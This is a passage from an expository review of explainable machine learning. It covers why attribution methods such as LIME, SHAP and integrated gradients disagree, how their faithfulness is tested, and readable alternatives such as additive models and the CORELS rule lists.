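Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. This held on every measure for both kinds of model that have gradients. Logistic regression shows why this pattern is expected. It computes a weighted sum of features and converts it into a probability. For the weighted sum, gradients and SmoothGrad recover the weights, while gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each weight times the feature's value. Converting the sum into a probability multiplies every feature's score by the same factor, so each ranking stays the same. A feature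 with a large weight and a small value can therefore be first in one ranking and last in the other.

Explainers can therefore disagree strongly even about a model simple enough to write on one line. They disagreed as much or more about the neural network. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complicated models are harder to approximate, so each explainer makes different errors. That may be true, but there was little reason to prefer the network here, because it was slightly less accurate than the logistic regression on both datasets (73% against 75% for the defendants and 64% against 65% for the borrowers).

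Disagreement was also generally stronger for the borrowers than for the defendants. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of features, which allows more possible rankings. Part of the difference in rank agreement comes from the measure itself, because its value for unrelated rankings drops from 1/7 to 1/20. The researchers also compared neural networks on four datasets with between 7 and 128 features, using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which don't have this drop. They saw no drastic change as the number of features grew, except that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

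### Words, image regions and pixels

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, to sort news sentences into four topics. Its accuracy was 91%. They treated each word as a feature and compared the 11 words each explainer ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement, the share of those words that two explainers put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs. Unrelated rankings would score about 0.02, so the explainers did agree a little.

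Feature agreement was higher for some pairs of methods. It was 0.61 between gradients and gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 for unrelated rankings. LIME had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, while KernelSHAP had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4.

Other research on language models also found little agreement. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, three related attribution methods and explanations based on attention, the weights that set how much each word counts in some networks. On tasks with one text or a pair of texts as input, none of the methods agreed in most cases. A follow-up by Neely et al., *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, included a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It found low agreement across all the methods for the transformer, and also for tasks with pairs of texts.

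Before this work, researchers often judged attention as an explanation by whether it agreed with attribution methods. Neely et al. advise against this, partly because of these results. If the attribution methods don't agree with each other, a mismatch with one of them is weak evidence against attention.

Krishna and colleagues also compared explainers on images. They used ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and 1,449 test images that people had divided into regions. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The gradient methods scored individual pixels and barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

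Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units explains the difference. People would hardly care about the exact order of thousands of pixels, and grouping pixels into regions removes much of this detail. But the comparison changes the explainers along with the units. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch regions on and off and fit a linear model to the results, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad already disagreed widely on the tables, which have no pixels. One could separate the two causes by adding up the pixel scores within each region and comparing all the methods again. Until someone does this for the same images, the 0.90 is weak evidence that image explanations are more dependable when they use regions.

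### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to see how people choose between explainers that disagree. Each person looked at five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained why the neural network had rated a defendant as high risk, and the researchers told participants to assume the rating was correct.

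Participants said the charts mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers, and completely agreed in 4%. Their judgements fit the measurements. Everyone who compared gradients with SmoothGrad thought the two agreed to some extent, while everyone who compared gradients with integrated gradients thought they disagreed.

It is less clear how typical the charts were. According to the paper's main text, they were chosen to show various levels of agreement, but according to its appendix, the defendant chosen for each pair of explainers was the one on whom they agreed most. If the appendix is right, the 68% probably understates how often people would see a disagreement.

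Participants who saw a disagreement then chose which explanation to rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP most often, in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, often because they thought SHAP suited tabular data or because they knew it better. Those who chose integrated gradients mostly cited its research paper. A method's reputation may be a reasonable starting point, but it can't show whether the method has described a particular network correctly.

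About a third of the reasons people gave for choosing an explanation were that it matched their intuition better. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought the data might be biased. If the network did rely on race, this surprising explanation would be worth keeping, but someone choosing by intuition could easily reject it.

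One participant gave a better answer, saying the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline or understand how the model behaved near this case. This is the main difference between integrated gradients and plain gradients.

The researchers also asked how people handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered them. Seven of these used rules of thumb, such as which software was easiest to use or which paper was most recent, and one wrote that data scientists resolve disagreements by "picking their favorite algorithm". Five were unsure what to do, and only two used a measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents relied on ad hoc rules or were uncertain, but that is 12 of the 14 people who had encountered disagreements, not 86% of all 25 participants. The numbers are too small to estimate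 how common each habit is.

### Five explainers on five online courses

Krishna and colleagues compared explainers one model at a time. Swamy and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Explainers*, asked how much the choice of explainer matters compared with the choice of course. They used five online courses from EPFL: two runs of a course on digital signal processing, and one each on geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. They first removed students who, two weeks into a course, were already almost certain to fail, because a simple model could identify these students from their early grades. This left 19,805 of about 76,000 students.

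For each course, they trained a recurrent network of the same design on 42 features per week, so a ten-week course gave 420 numbers per student. They then ran LIME, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP (a closely related way to estimate Shapley values), DiCE and CEM on the same 100 students per course. Half had passed and half had failed, and they ranged from cases where the network was confident and right to cases where it was confident and wrong. Explaining every student was impractical because the counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student.

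On the first signal processing course, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 93.9%. The researchers averaged each explainer's scores over the 100 students and took its top five features. The five lists contained 13 different features in total. Identical lists would have contained 5 and unrelated lists about 20, so the explainers partly agreed on which features mattered.

The explainers differed more on when in the course students' behaviour mattered. LIME gave high scores to a few features and found important behaviour only in the second half. CEM also found important behaviour in the first weeks, such as the share of videos a student watched in week one. A teacher deciding when to offer help would start earlier using CEM than using LIME.

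Swamy and colleagues compared the explainers in three ways. The first was Spearman's rank correlation, as in the loan example. The second was the Jensen-Shannon distance, which treats each explanation as a set of shares adding up to one. For explanations with shares P and Q and their average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

distance = √( ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ) )

With base-2 logarithms, the measure runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares that don't overlap. The two loan explanations are 0.21 apart once their signs are removed, so they look rather similar on this measure. The third was principal component analysis, which reduces each long list of scores to a point on a chart so that similar lists appear close together.

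All three gave similar results. The two SHAP methods were close together on every course, as their design would suggest, and LIME was far from all the other methods. DiCE was usually nearer to the SHAP methods than CEM was, even though DiCE and CEM both search for altered students. Some results varied by course. On the microcontroller course, for example, every method except LIME correlated strongly with the others. But the points on the chart grouped by explainer, not by course. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the choice of explainer influenced the scores much more than the model or the data did.

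The courses came from one university, two of them were runs of the same course, and all five networks used the same features. Students may fail these courses for similar reasons, and a good explainer would then give similar answers for each, which makes the finding a little less alarming. It is more worrying that explainers gave different answers for the same student and the same network. The study also removed the signs from the scores to make the methods comparable, so it could not detect explainers disagreeing about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, as in the bankruptcy case.

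Swamy and colleagues also tried to check the explanations against the curriculum. In the signal processing course, week five builds on weeks three and four, so they expected a network predicting the week-five assignment to use behaviour from week four. LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave it some weight. Week nine builds on weeks five and six, but LIME's top scores for that assignment were in week nine itself. But the curriculum describes what students need to learn, and the network may have predicted well without using behaviour from the earlier weeks. An explainer that gave those weeks no weight would then have been right.

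### Do the same explainers always disagree?

If disagreement is systematic, the same families of methods should differ in the same way across datasets, and people could learn the pattern once and allow for it. Some evidence supports this. On both tables, gradients and SmoothGrad formed one group, and gradient times input and integrated gradients formed another. On all five courses, the SHAP methods agreed with each other but differed from LIME.

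The pattern does not hold across kinds of data. Gradients and gradient times input disagreed strongly on tabular data but shared most of their top words on text. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more on image regions than on tabular data or text.

Studies also differ on how closely LIME agrees with other explainers. Krishna and colleagues found that it agreed most with the others on tables and text, while Swamy and colleagues found that it agreed least. The two studies compared it with different methods, since Swamy and colleagues used no gradient-based methods and Krishna and colleagues used no counterfactual ones. The number of features may also matter. Swamy and colleagues attribute LIME's disagreement to its selecting only a few features, which would matter more with 420 numbers per student than with seven per defendant. LIME's weaker correlations on Krishna and colleagues' 128-feature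 dataset are consistent with this, although KernelSHAP's correlations were also weaker there.

A bank therefore can't learn from a published study how far LIME and SHAP will differ on its own loan model. It can measure this by running both on a few hundred past applications, with the settings it plans to use, and counting how often they give different main reasons for a refusal.

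## Can anyone tell which explanation is right?

A bank can count how often LIME and SHAP give different reasons for refusing a loan, but it can't tell from the count which reasons are right. Real black boxes come with no known correct explanations to check against, because anyone who knew what drove each prediction would not need an explainer. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and each test relies on an assumption about how a correct explanation would behave.

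### Deleting features, with and without retraining

The most common test deletes the features an explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If the model depended on those features, its prediction should change a lot. A companion test keeps only the top features and deletes the rest, and here the prediction should hardly change. DeYoung and colleagues used both on text in 2020, under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

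comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top features)

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

Both tests assume that the model still makes sensible predictions when features are missing. Setting a student's sessions to zero while leaving the hours per session at four creates an impossible combination. The training data contained no such student, so the network's prediction may change merely because the input is strange.

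ROAR (Remove and Retrain) avoids this problem. Researchers remove the top-ranked features from every case in the data, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained only on the reduced data, the missing features don't make its inputs unfamiliar. But the test now measures the accuracy of a different model from the one being explained. Suppose that each passed quiz is also recorded as a click, and that the original network uses only the quizzes. Removing the quizzes doesn't lower accuracy, because the new network can use the clicks instead. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explainer that had correctly ranked quizzes first. It measures how much the removed features add to the information the remaining features carry about the outcome, which can differ from how much the original network used them.

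### Random weights and synthetic data

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in 2018, which replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and compares the explanations before and after. Randomising the weights erases everything the network learned, so an explanation that stays the same can't depend on it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that explanations of image predictions often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without any training. Such an outline can look convincing even though it doesn't depend on what the network learned, because it marks the objects a person would look at. The check can only rule explainers out, because an explanation that changes with the weights may still be wrong.

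Synthetic data comes closest to providing a known correct explanation. Researchers write down a rule, generate data from it, train a model and check whether the explainer recovers the rule. OpenXAI, a public benchmark from 2022, includes such data, along with tests that perturb features. The approach assumes that the model learned the researchers' rule. If the model learned another way to predict the outcome, an explainer that described it correctly would score lower. Koenen and Wright also point out that comparatively few studies have tested explainers for neural networks against known answers on tabular data.

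Even when the rule is known, people can disagree about which explanation is right. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age for reasons unrelated to the disease, so a good model subtracts the part due to age. Age therefore improves the prediction, even though age alone is no help in predicting the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all assign importance to suppressors, and explanations that do so score better on deletion tests, because the model gets worse when age is removed.

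Haufe and colleagues treat this as a failure because they want important features to be statistically associated with the outcome. By the definition of faithfulness used here, the explainers are right, because the model does use age. The mistake happens when a doctor concludes from the explanation that older patients are more likely to have the disease. A doctor could make the same mistake when reading the weights of a simple linear model, so replacing the black box would not prevent it.

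### The tests pick different winners

The three-feature example shows how easily tests can conflict. For the student with one session of four hours and one passed quiz, whose prediction was 7 points, gradients gave the scores (4, 1, 3) and Shapley values from a zero baseline gave (2, 2, 3). The table applies three tests, using only the top feature for the two deletion tests. The third, infidelity, treats the scores as slopes and compares the changes they predict with the changes that actually happen:

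infidelity = average of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of scores and I is a change to the input. In the table, the changes add one unit to each feature in turn.

| Test | Better result | Gradients (sessions first) | Shapley values (quizzes first) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 4 | 3 | Gradients |
| Sufficiency | Lower | 7 | 4 | Shapley values |
| Infidelity | Lower | 0 | 1.67 | Gradients |

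Deleting the sessions lowers the student's predicted score more than deleting the quiz does. But if only the sessions remain, they have no length and add no points, while the quiz alone still adds three. Neither test contains an error, because deleting a feature measures how much the prediction depends on it, and keeping only that feature measures how well it supports a prediction by itself.

The problem also appears with real models. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared the available tests on tabular classification problems and found that they disagreed, which leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to explanations that four language models wrote for their own answers. On a set of commonsense questions, the two tests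 disagreed on an average of 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. The rate ranged from 36% for one model to 54% for another.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight tests of faithfulness in a common form to see where they differ. They argue that the tests check different claims. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a list of features could mean that the prediction depends on those features, that they are enough to support it, or that their scores predict what happens when a feature changes. Someone has to decide which claim is meant before checking it, and Shanklin and colleagues think that decision should depend on the explanation's purpose.

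They apply this to the notices American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Their illustration used a strong reference profile, with every predictor at a favourable 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. One example in the official guidance also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score as the reference.

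Knowing the purpose of the notice is less help in choosing an explanation when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Factors could instead be ranked by the effect of correcting each one alone, but when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose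 between the two rankings, and a better test of faithfulness probably couldn't settle the choice.

Haufe and colleagues report a concern that developers can make their own explainer look especially faithful by choosing a test that favors it. A developer can also make a biased model produce explanations that show no sign of bias, so such explanations don't prove that a model is unbiased.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

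People often read an attribution as advice about what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether this can work, and prove that for many popular methods it can't without further assumptions about the model. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline.
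- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and researchers often present them as advantages.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the student's own, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. A baseline of zero, or one made up of the training data, almost always does. Second, the model must belong to a class flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the student and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size satisfy this.

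Suppose a teacher uses a score to decide whether more study would raise or lower a student's prediction. Let the sensitivity be her worst-case chance of being right among models where it would lower the prediction, and the specificity her worst-case chance among models where it would raise it. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "raise" gives 0 + 1 = 1. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a sum above 1.

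The proof constructs pairs of models that get the same score but behave in opposite ways. In a version with one feature, a student studies four hours and the baseline is zero hours. Model A gives one point per hour. Model B gives two points per hour for the first three hours and subtracts two points for every hour after that. Both predict 0 points at the baseline and 4 points for this student, so every complete method gives hours a score of 4 in both models. One more hour would add a point in model A and subtract two in model B. The score of 4 correctly compares the student with the baseline, but the baseline may be far from the student, and the predictions can rise or fall anywhere in between.

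The guarantee fails because of the worst models in the class, and explainers might do better on the models people actually train. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and examined 20 cases per network. They found the true answer by moving a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recording how the output changed. They then tested how well each explainer's scores predicted whether increasing the feature would raise the output and whether the feature had a substantial effect.

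SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The choice of baseline changed the results for integrated gradients, and the researchers saw no way to know the right baseline in advance. These results suggest that the problem the theorem describes is not limited to artificial cases. But they concern small changes to single features, so they do not show that Shapley values are useless for comparing a student with the class average.

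The theorem leaves several options open. Most attribution methods work on linear models. Gradients reliably show whether the output reacts to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model again many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate L, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε from changes of up to δ. With n random tries, the chance of detecting it is

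1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. If L = 1, five tries give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output from changes of up to 5% in one feature. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. A bank or a regulator could do this easily, but a refused applicant usually has no access to the model.

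### Training a model so that its explainers agree

Other researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement itself. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty during training for every case on which two explainers disagree:

loss = (1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement

The constant λ sets how much agreement matters. Disagreement falls as the two lists of scores become more correlated in both their values and rankings. The researchers used gradients and integrated gradients to produce the two lists, and trained small networks on three tables with six or seven features each.

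With λ = 0.5 on the California Housing data, gradients and integrated gradients ranked 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, also rose, from 56% to 79%.

The cost in accuracy varied. These are the average test accuracies, with a linear model for comparison:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement (λ = 0.5) |
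|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss acceptable as long as the network still beats the linear model, which people could read directly. On California Housing, the training removed about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. A version that rewarded only the correlation of the raw scores fell to 80.3%, below the linear model, so the linear model would have been the better choice.

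Agreement would be worthless if the explainers no longer reflected the model's behavior. To check this, the researchers added as many random features as there were real ones and measured the share of cases in which a random feature ranked in the top five. Training for agreement often lowered that share. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, it fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. But for SHAP on California Housing, where agreement had improved so much, it rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. Ranking the features at random would give a share above 98%, so the explainers still did much better than chance. The test can't detect a wrong ordering of the real features, though.

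Training for agreement also made the networks more nearly linear, but that alone does not explain the gain. When the researchers made other networks more linear by a standard method, agreement barely improved. This is unsurprising, since gradients and integrated gradients can disagree even about a linear model.

Retraining a model to make its explanations agree produces a different model. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, shows how much explanations can change when a network is retrained. Networks that differed only in their random seed all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52. A bank that retrains its model for agreement can't use the new explanations to justify the old model's refusals. It can use them only for future decisions made with the new model.

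Swamy's thesis examines adversarial training as a way to make explanations more stable. This method trains a network on inputs slightly altered to mislead it. But a stable explanation may not be faithful to the model. An explainer that named quizzes as the main factor for every student would be perfectly stable, regardless of how the model made its predictions.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement between two explainers is good evidence that they are right only if they are likely to make different mistakes. KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP estimate the same values, so their agreement mostly shows that both took enough samples. Explainers that look unrelated can also share a weakness. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which image explainers favoured eye-catching parts of the picture, whether or not those parts carried information about the answer, so several explainers could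 highlight the same object and all be wrong about the model.

Explainers can also agree while measuring something other than what the user wants to know. For the quiz score that flattens out, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME with small shifts all make quizzes look unimportant. A teacher who wants to know whether the quizzes helped the student would be misled by all three. Schwarzschild and colleagues offer agreement as a sanity check that makes the choice of explainer matter less, and say that it does not in itself make a model more interpretable.

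Averaging the explanations has similar limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention earlier work that combined several explainers into new, more stable scores. Averaging makes sense when the scores are noisy estimates of the same quantity, because it works like taking more samples. An average of different quantities has no clear meaning. In the student example, the average of gradients and Shapley values is (3, 1.5, 3). Another session would add 4 points, and the sessions' share of the prediction is 2 points, so the average of 3 describes neither. The average also creates a tie between sessions and quizzes that appears in neither method's scores.

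A more cautious option is to report only what the methods agree on. Gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline both rank quizzes above hours. But Shapley values with the other baseline, (1, 1, 1), rank hours first, so even this conclusion depends on which methods are compared.

### Finding regions where explainers agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to two causes, interactions between features and correlations between them. It leaves the model unchanged and divides the data into groups in which these matter less. One of its examples contains the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaging over x₂ gives x₁ no effect, while keeping x₂ at its actual value gives x₁ a strong one. If the cases with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 are explained separately, both methods give an effect of 3x₁ in the first group and −3x₁ in the second.

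GRANITE finds such groups with a decision tree. At each step it tries many ways of splitting the data on one feature, computes both explanations within each part, and keeps the split that brings them closest together. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals, using three kinds of model. They compared curves showing how each prediction changes with a feature to the average of those curves. After one split, 26% to 30% of the original disagreement remained, and after three levels of splits (up to eight groups), 3% to 4% did. The disagreement between marginal and conditional curves comes from correlated features, and 11% to 16% of it remained.

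The groups themselves can be informative. The tree separated working days from other days, and the curves showed rentals peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on the rest. An average over all days would have obscured both patterns. None of this reduces accuracy, because the model stays the same.

The reader has more to take in, since there may be eight explanations instead of one. Herbinger and colleagues say the method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Smooth interactions may need many groups. The product of sessions and hours in the student example is smooth, so the tree would have to keep splitting the students into narrower bands. The definition of disagreement also covers only interactions and the way methods fill in absent features, so gradients and Shapley values can still differ within a group if a feature's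 effect is curved.

Agreement within a group is meaningful for this kind of disagreement, because once the interactions are gone, each feature acts separately and the methods have no joint effect to divide. With correlated features, splitting can also produce agreement by removing the variation that the explanation was supposed to be about. Suppose again that passed quizzes and clicks on quizzes are always equal, and that the model uses only the quizzes. Marginal sampling gave all the credit to the quizzes, while conditional sampling divided it equally. If we split the students by whether they passed a quiz, neither feature varies within either group, so both methods give both features a score of zero. A teacher can then no longer learn from the explanations whether the quizzes or the clicks raised the prediction.

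## Additive models and rule lists, and what they cost in accuracy

A university that can't tell which explainer is right could replace its network with a model that people can read. Rudin's argument that explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere supports the switch only if the readable model predicts about as well as the network. For tabular data, the usual candidates are additive models, which add up one curve per feature, and rule lists, which are chains of if-then statements.

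### One curve for each feature

A linear model gives each feature a single weight, so the tenth quiz has to count as much as the first. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve. The GA²M version adds terms for pairs of features:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is the joint term for features i and j. The left-hand side is the log odds, which converts the probability to a score that can take any value. If the model predicts a quantity such as points, that quantity replaces the log odds.

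Suppose a hospital uses such a model to predict whether patients with pneumonia will die. For one invented patient, the terms are

−1.0 + 0.9 (age) − 0.4 (asthma) + 0.5 (blood pressure) = 0

A score of 0 means a risk of 1 / (1 + e⁰) = 50%. Without the asthma term the score would be 0.4 and the risk about 60%, so a doctor can see that the term lowered this patient's predicted risk by about ten percentage points. The size of this effect depends on the other terms. If they added up to −3, the same −0.4 would lower the risk only from 4.7% to 3.2%.

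The doctor doesn't need an explainer, because these four numbers are the whole calculation. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore calls such models' explanations of single predictions exact. The curves also describe the whole model, and a reader can find on them both quantities that explainers disagree about. On the curve for quizzes, the gradient is the slope at the student's position, and the integrated gradients score from a zero baseline is how far the curve rises between zero quizzes and that position.

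Pair terms remove the need to divide credit for a joint effect. The earlier formula for a student's points, x₁·x₂ + 3·x₃, is a GA²M with one pair term and one curve. The pair term credits the four study points to sessions and hours together, and a heat map can show its value for every combination of the two.

A plain GAM can't represent the product. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares GAMs with and without pair terms on artificial data, using R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. In one case, pair terms raised R² from 0.731 to 0.979. Pair terms aren't always enough, though. In another case they raised R² from 0.476 to only 0.711, while the paper's own model, which allows a feature's curve to depend on conditions, reached 0.990.

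### How software fits the curves

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, review several ways to fit the curves. Older methods use splines, which are smooth chains of simple pieces. A spline has adjustable values θ₁, θ₂, … at fixed points along the feature, and a common way to prevent needless wiggles is to add a penalty for bends to the prediction error:

penalty = Σ (θₖ₊₂ − 2θₖ₊₁ + θₖ)²

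The penalty is zero for a straight line and grows as the curve changes direction more sharply.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which Microsoft Research developed, adapts a method behind some of the most accurate black boxes for tables. Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost add up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. An EBM does the same but allows each tree to use only one feature:

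1. Start with a constant prediction for everyone.
2. Fit a very small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve.
3. Do the same for the second feature, then the third, and so on, and repeat the cycle thousands of times.
4. Rank the pairs of features by how much of the remaining error a quick approximation of each pair could remove, and fit terms for the best pairs in the same way.

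Each tree in the first three steps uses one feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to a single curve with many small jumps. Software can store the curve as a table and discard the trees.

A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each curve and trains the networks together. Nobody can read their weights, but each network takes one number and returns one number, so a plot shows everything it does.

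### The patients with asthma

The invented patient's asthma term resembles a real one. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A different system, which learned readable rules from the same data, found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew this was because hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A model that used this pattern to send patients with asthma home would have put them in danger. The researchers decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed.

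In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA²M to the pneumonia data. It predicted about as well as the black-box models they compared it with. Its asthma term was negative, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Doctors could see and change each of these terms.

Patients with asthma did die less often under the care they received, so learning this pattern would have improved the model's measured accuracy on other patients from the same hospitals. To find the problem, a doctor had to be able to read the model's asthma term and know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors could easily have missed a similar pattern in a less familiar blood test.

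Removing the term only partly fixes the problem. In the invented example, it raises the predicted risk to 60%, the same as for a similar patient without asthma. A patient with asthma who doesn't get intensive care may be in more danger than that, and the data contain few such patients. Other features, such as asthma medication, may also reflect part of the same pattern.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack from a survey of 442,067 Americans. At the chosen threshold, the model detected about 75% of the cases among women and 89% among men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Setting the term for sex and all its pair terms to zero reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and the remaining gap came from features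 that correlate with sex. Adding a separate constant for each sex reduced it to 1.0 point.

Using separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap almost as much, to 1.3 points. It also reduced XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points, so the researchers could repair a black box too. But with the EBM, they could also see that sex affected the predictions in combination with age, general health and smoking.

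### Rule lists

Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues published a method for finding rule lists in 2017 under the name CORELS, for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. Rudin gives an example that CORELS found in data on defendants in Florida:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
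- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses a much longer questionnaire. A defendant can check which rule applied and whether the age and number of offences were correct. They can also object to the rule itself, for example because it treats a man differently on his 21st birthday.

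CORELS starts with a set of candidate conditions and looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the cases.

Trying every list would take too long, since 100 candidate conditions give about 94 million ordered lists of four rules. CORELS eliminates most of them without examining them individually. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 30% of cases. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, its score is 0.33. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 32% of all cases. Later rules can't correct these errors, because they apply only to cases that the first two didn't cover. Every list with this beginning scores at least 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34, so CORELS can discard them all, including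 9,506 lists of four rules. When no candidates remain, the best list found must have the lowest possible score.

The proof covers only the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. It doesn't guarantee that the list will predict well for new defendants, or that no curve or larger model would do better. But a developer can attribute a disappointing result to the form of the model or the data, because the search didn't miss a better list.

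### Rudin's argument that a readable model usually exists

Many people assume that a more readable model has to be less accurate. Rudin disputes this for data with meaningful features, using the idea of a Rashomon set. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(M) is the error of model M and M* is the best model, the Rashomon set is

{ M : L(M) ≤ L(M*) + ε }

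so it contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the best. Rudin argues that for many datasets this set is large. A large set is likely to contain models of many different kinds, and some of them are probably readable.

The argument makes it plausible that readable models exist but doesn't prove it, since a large set could still consist entirely of complicated models. It is most convincing when chance strongly affects the outcome. If students with identical records often get different results, no model can predict every result, and the subtle patterns a complicated model could learn may add little accuracy.

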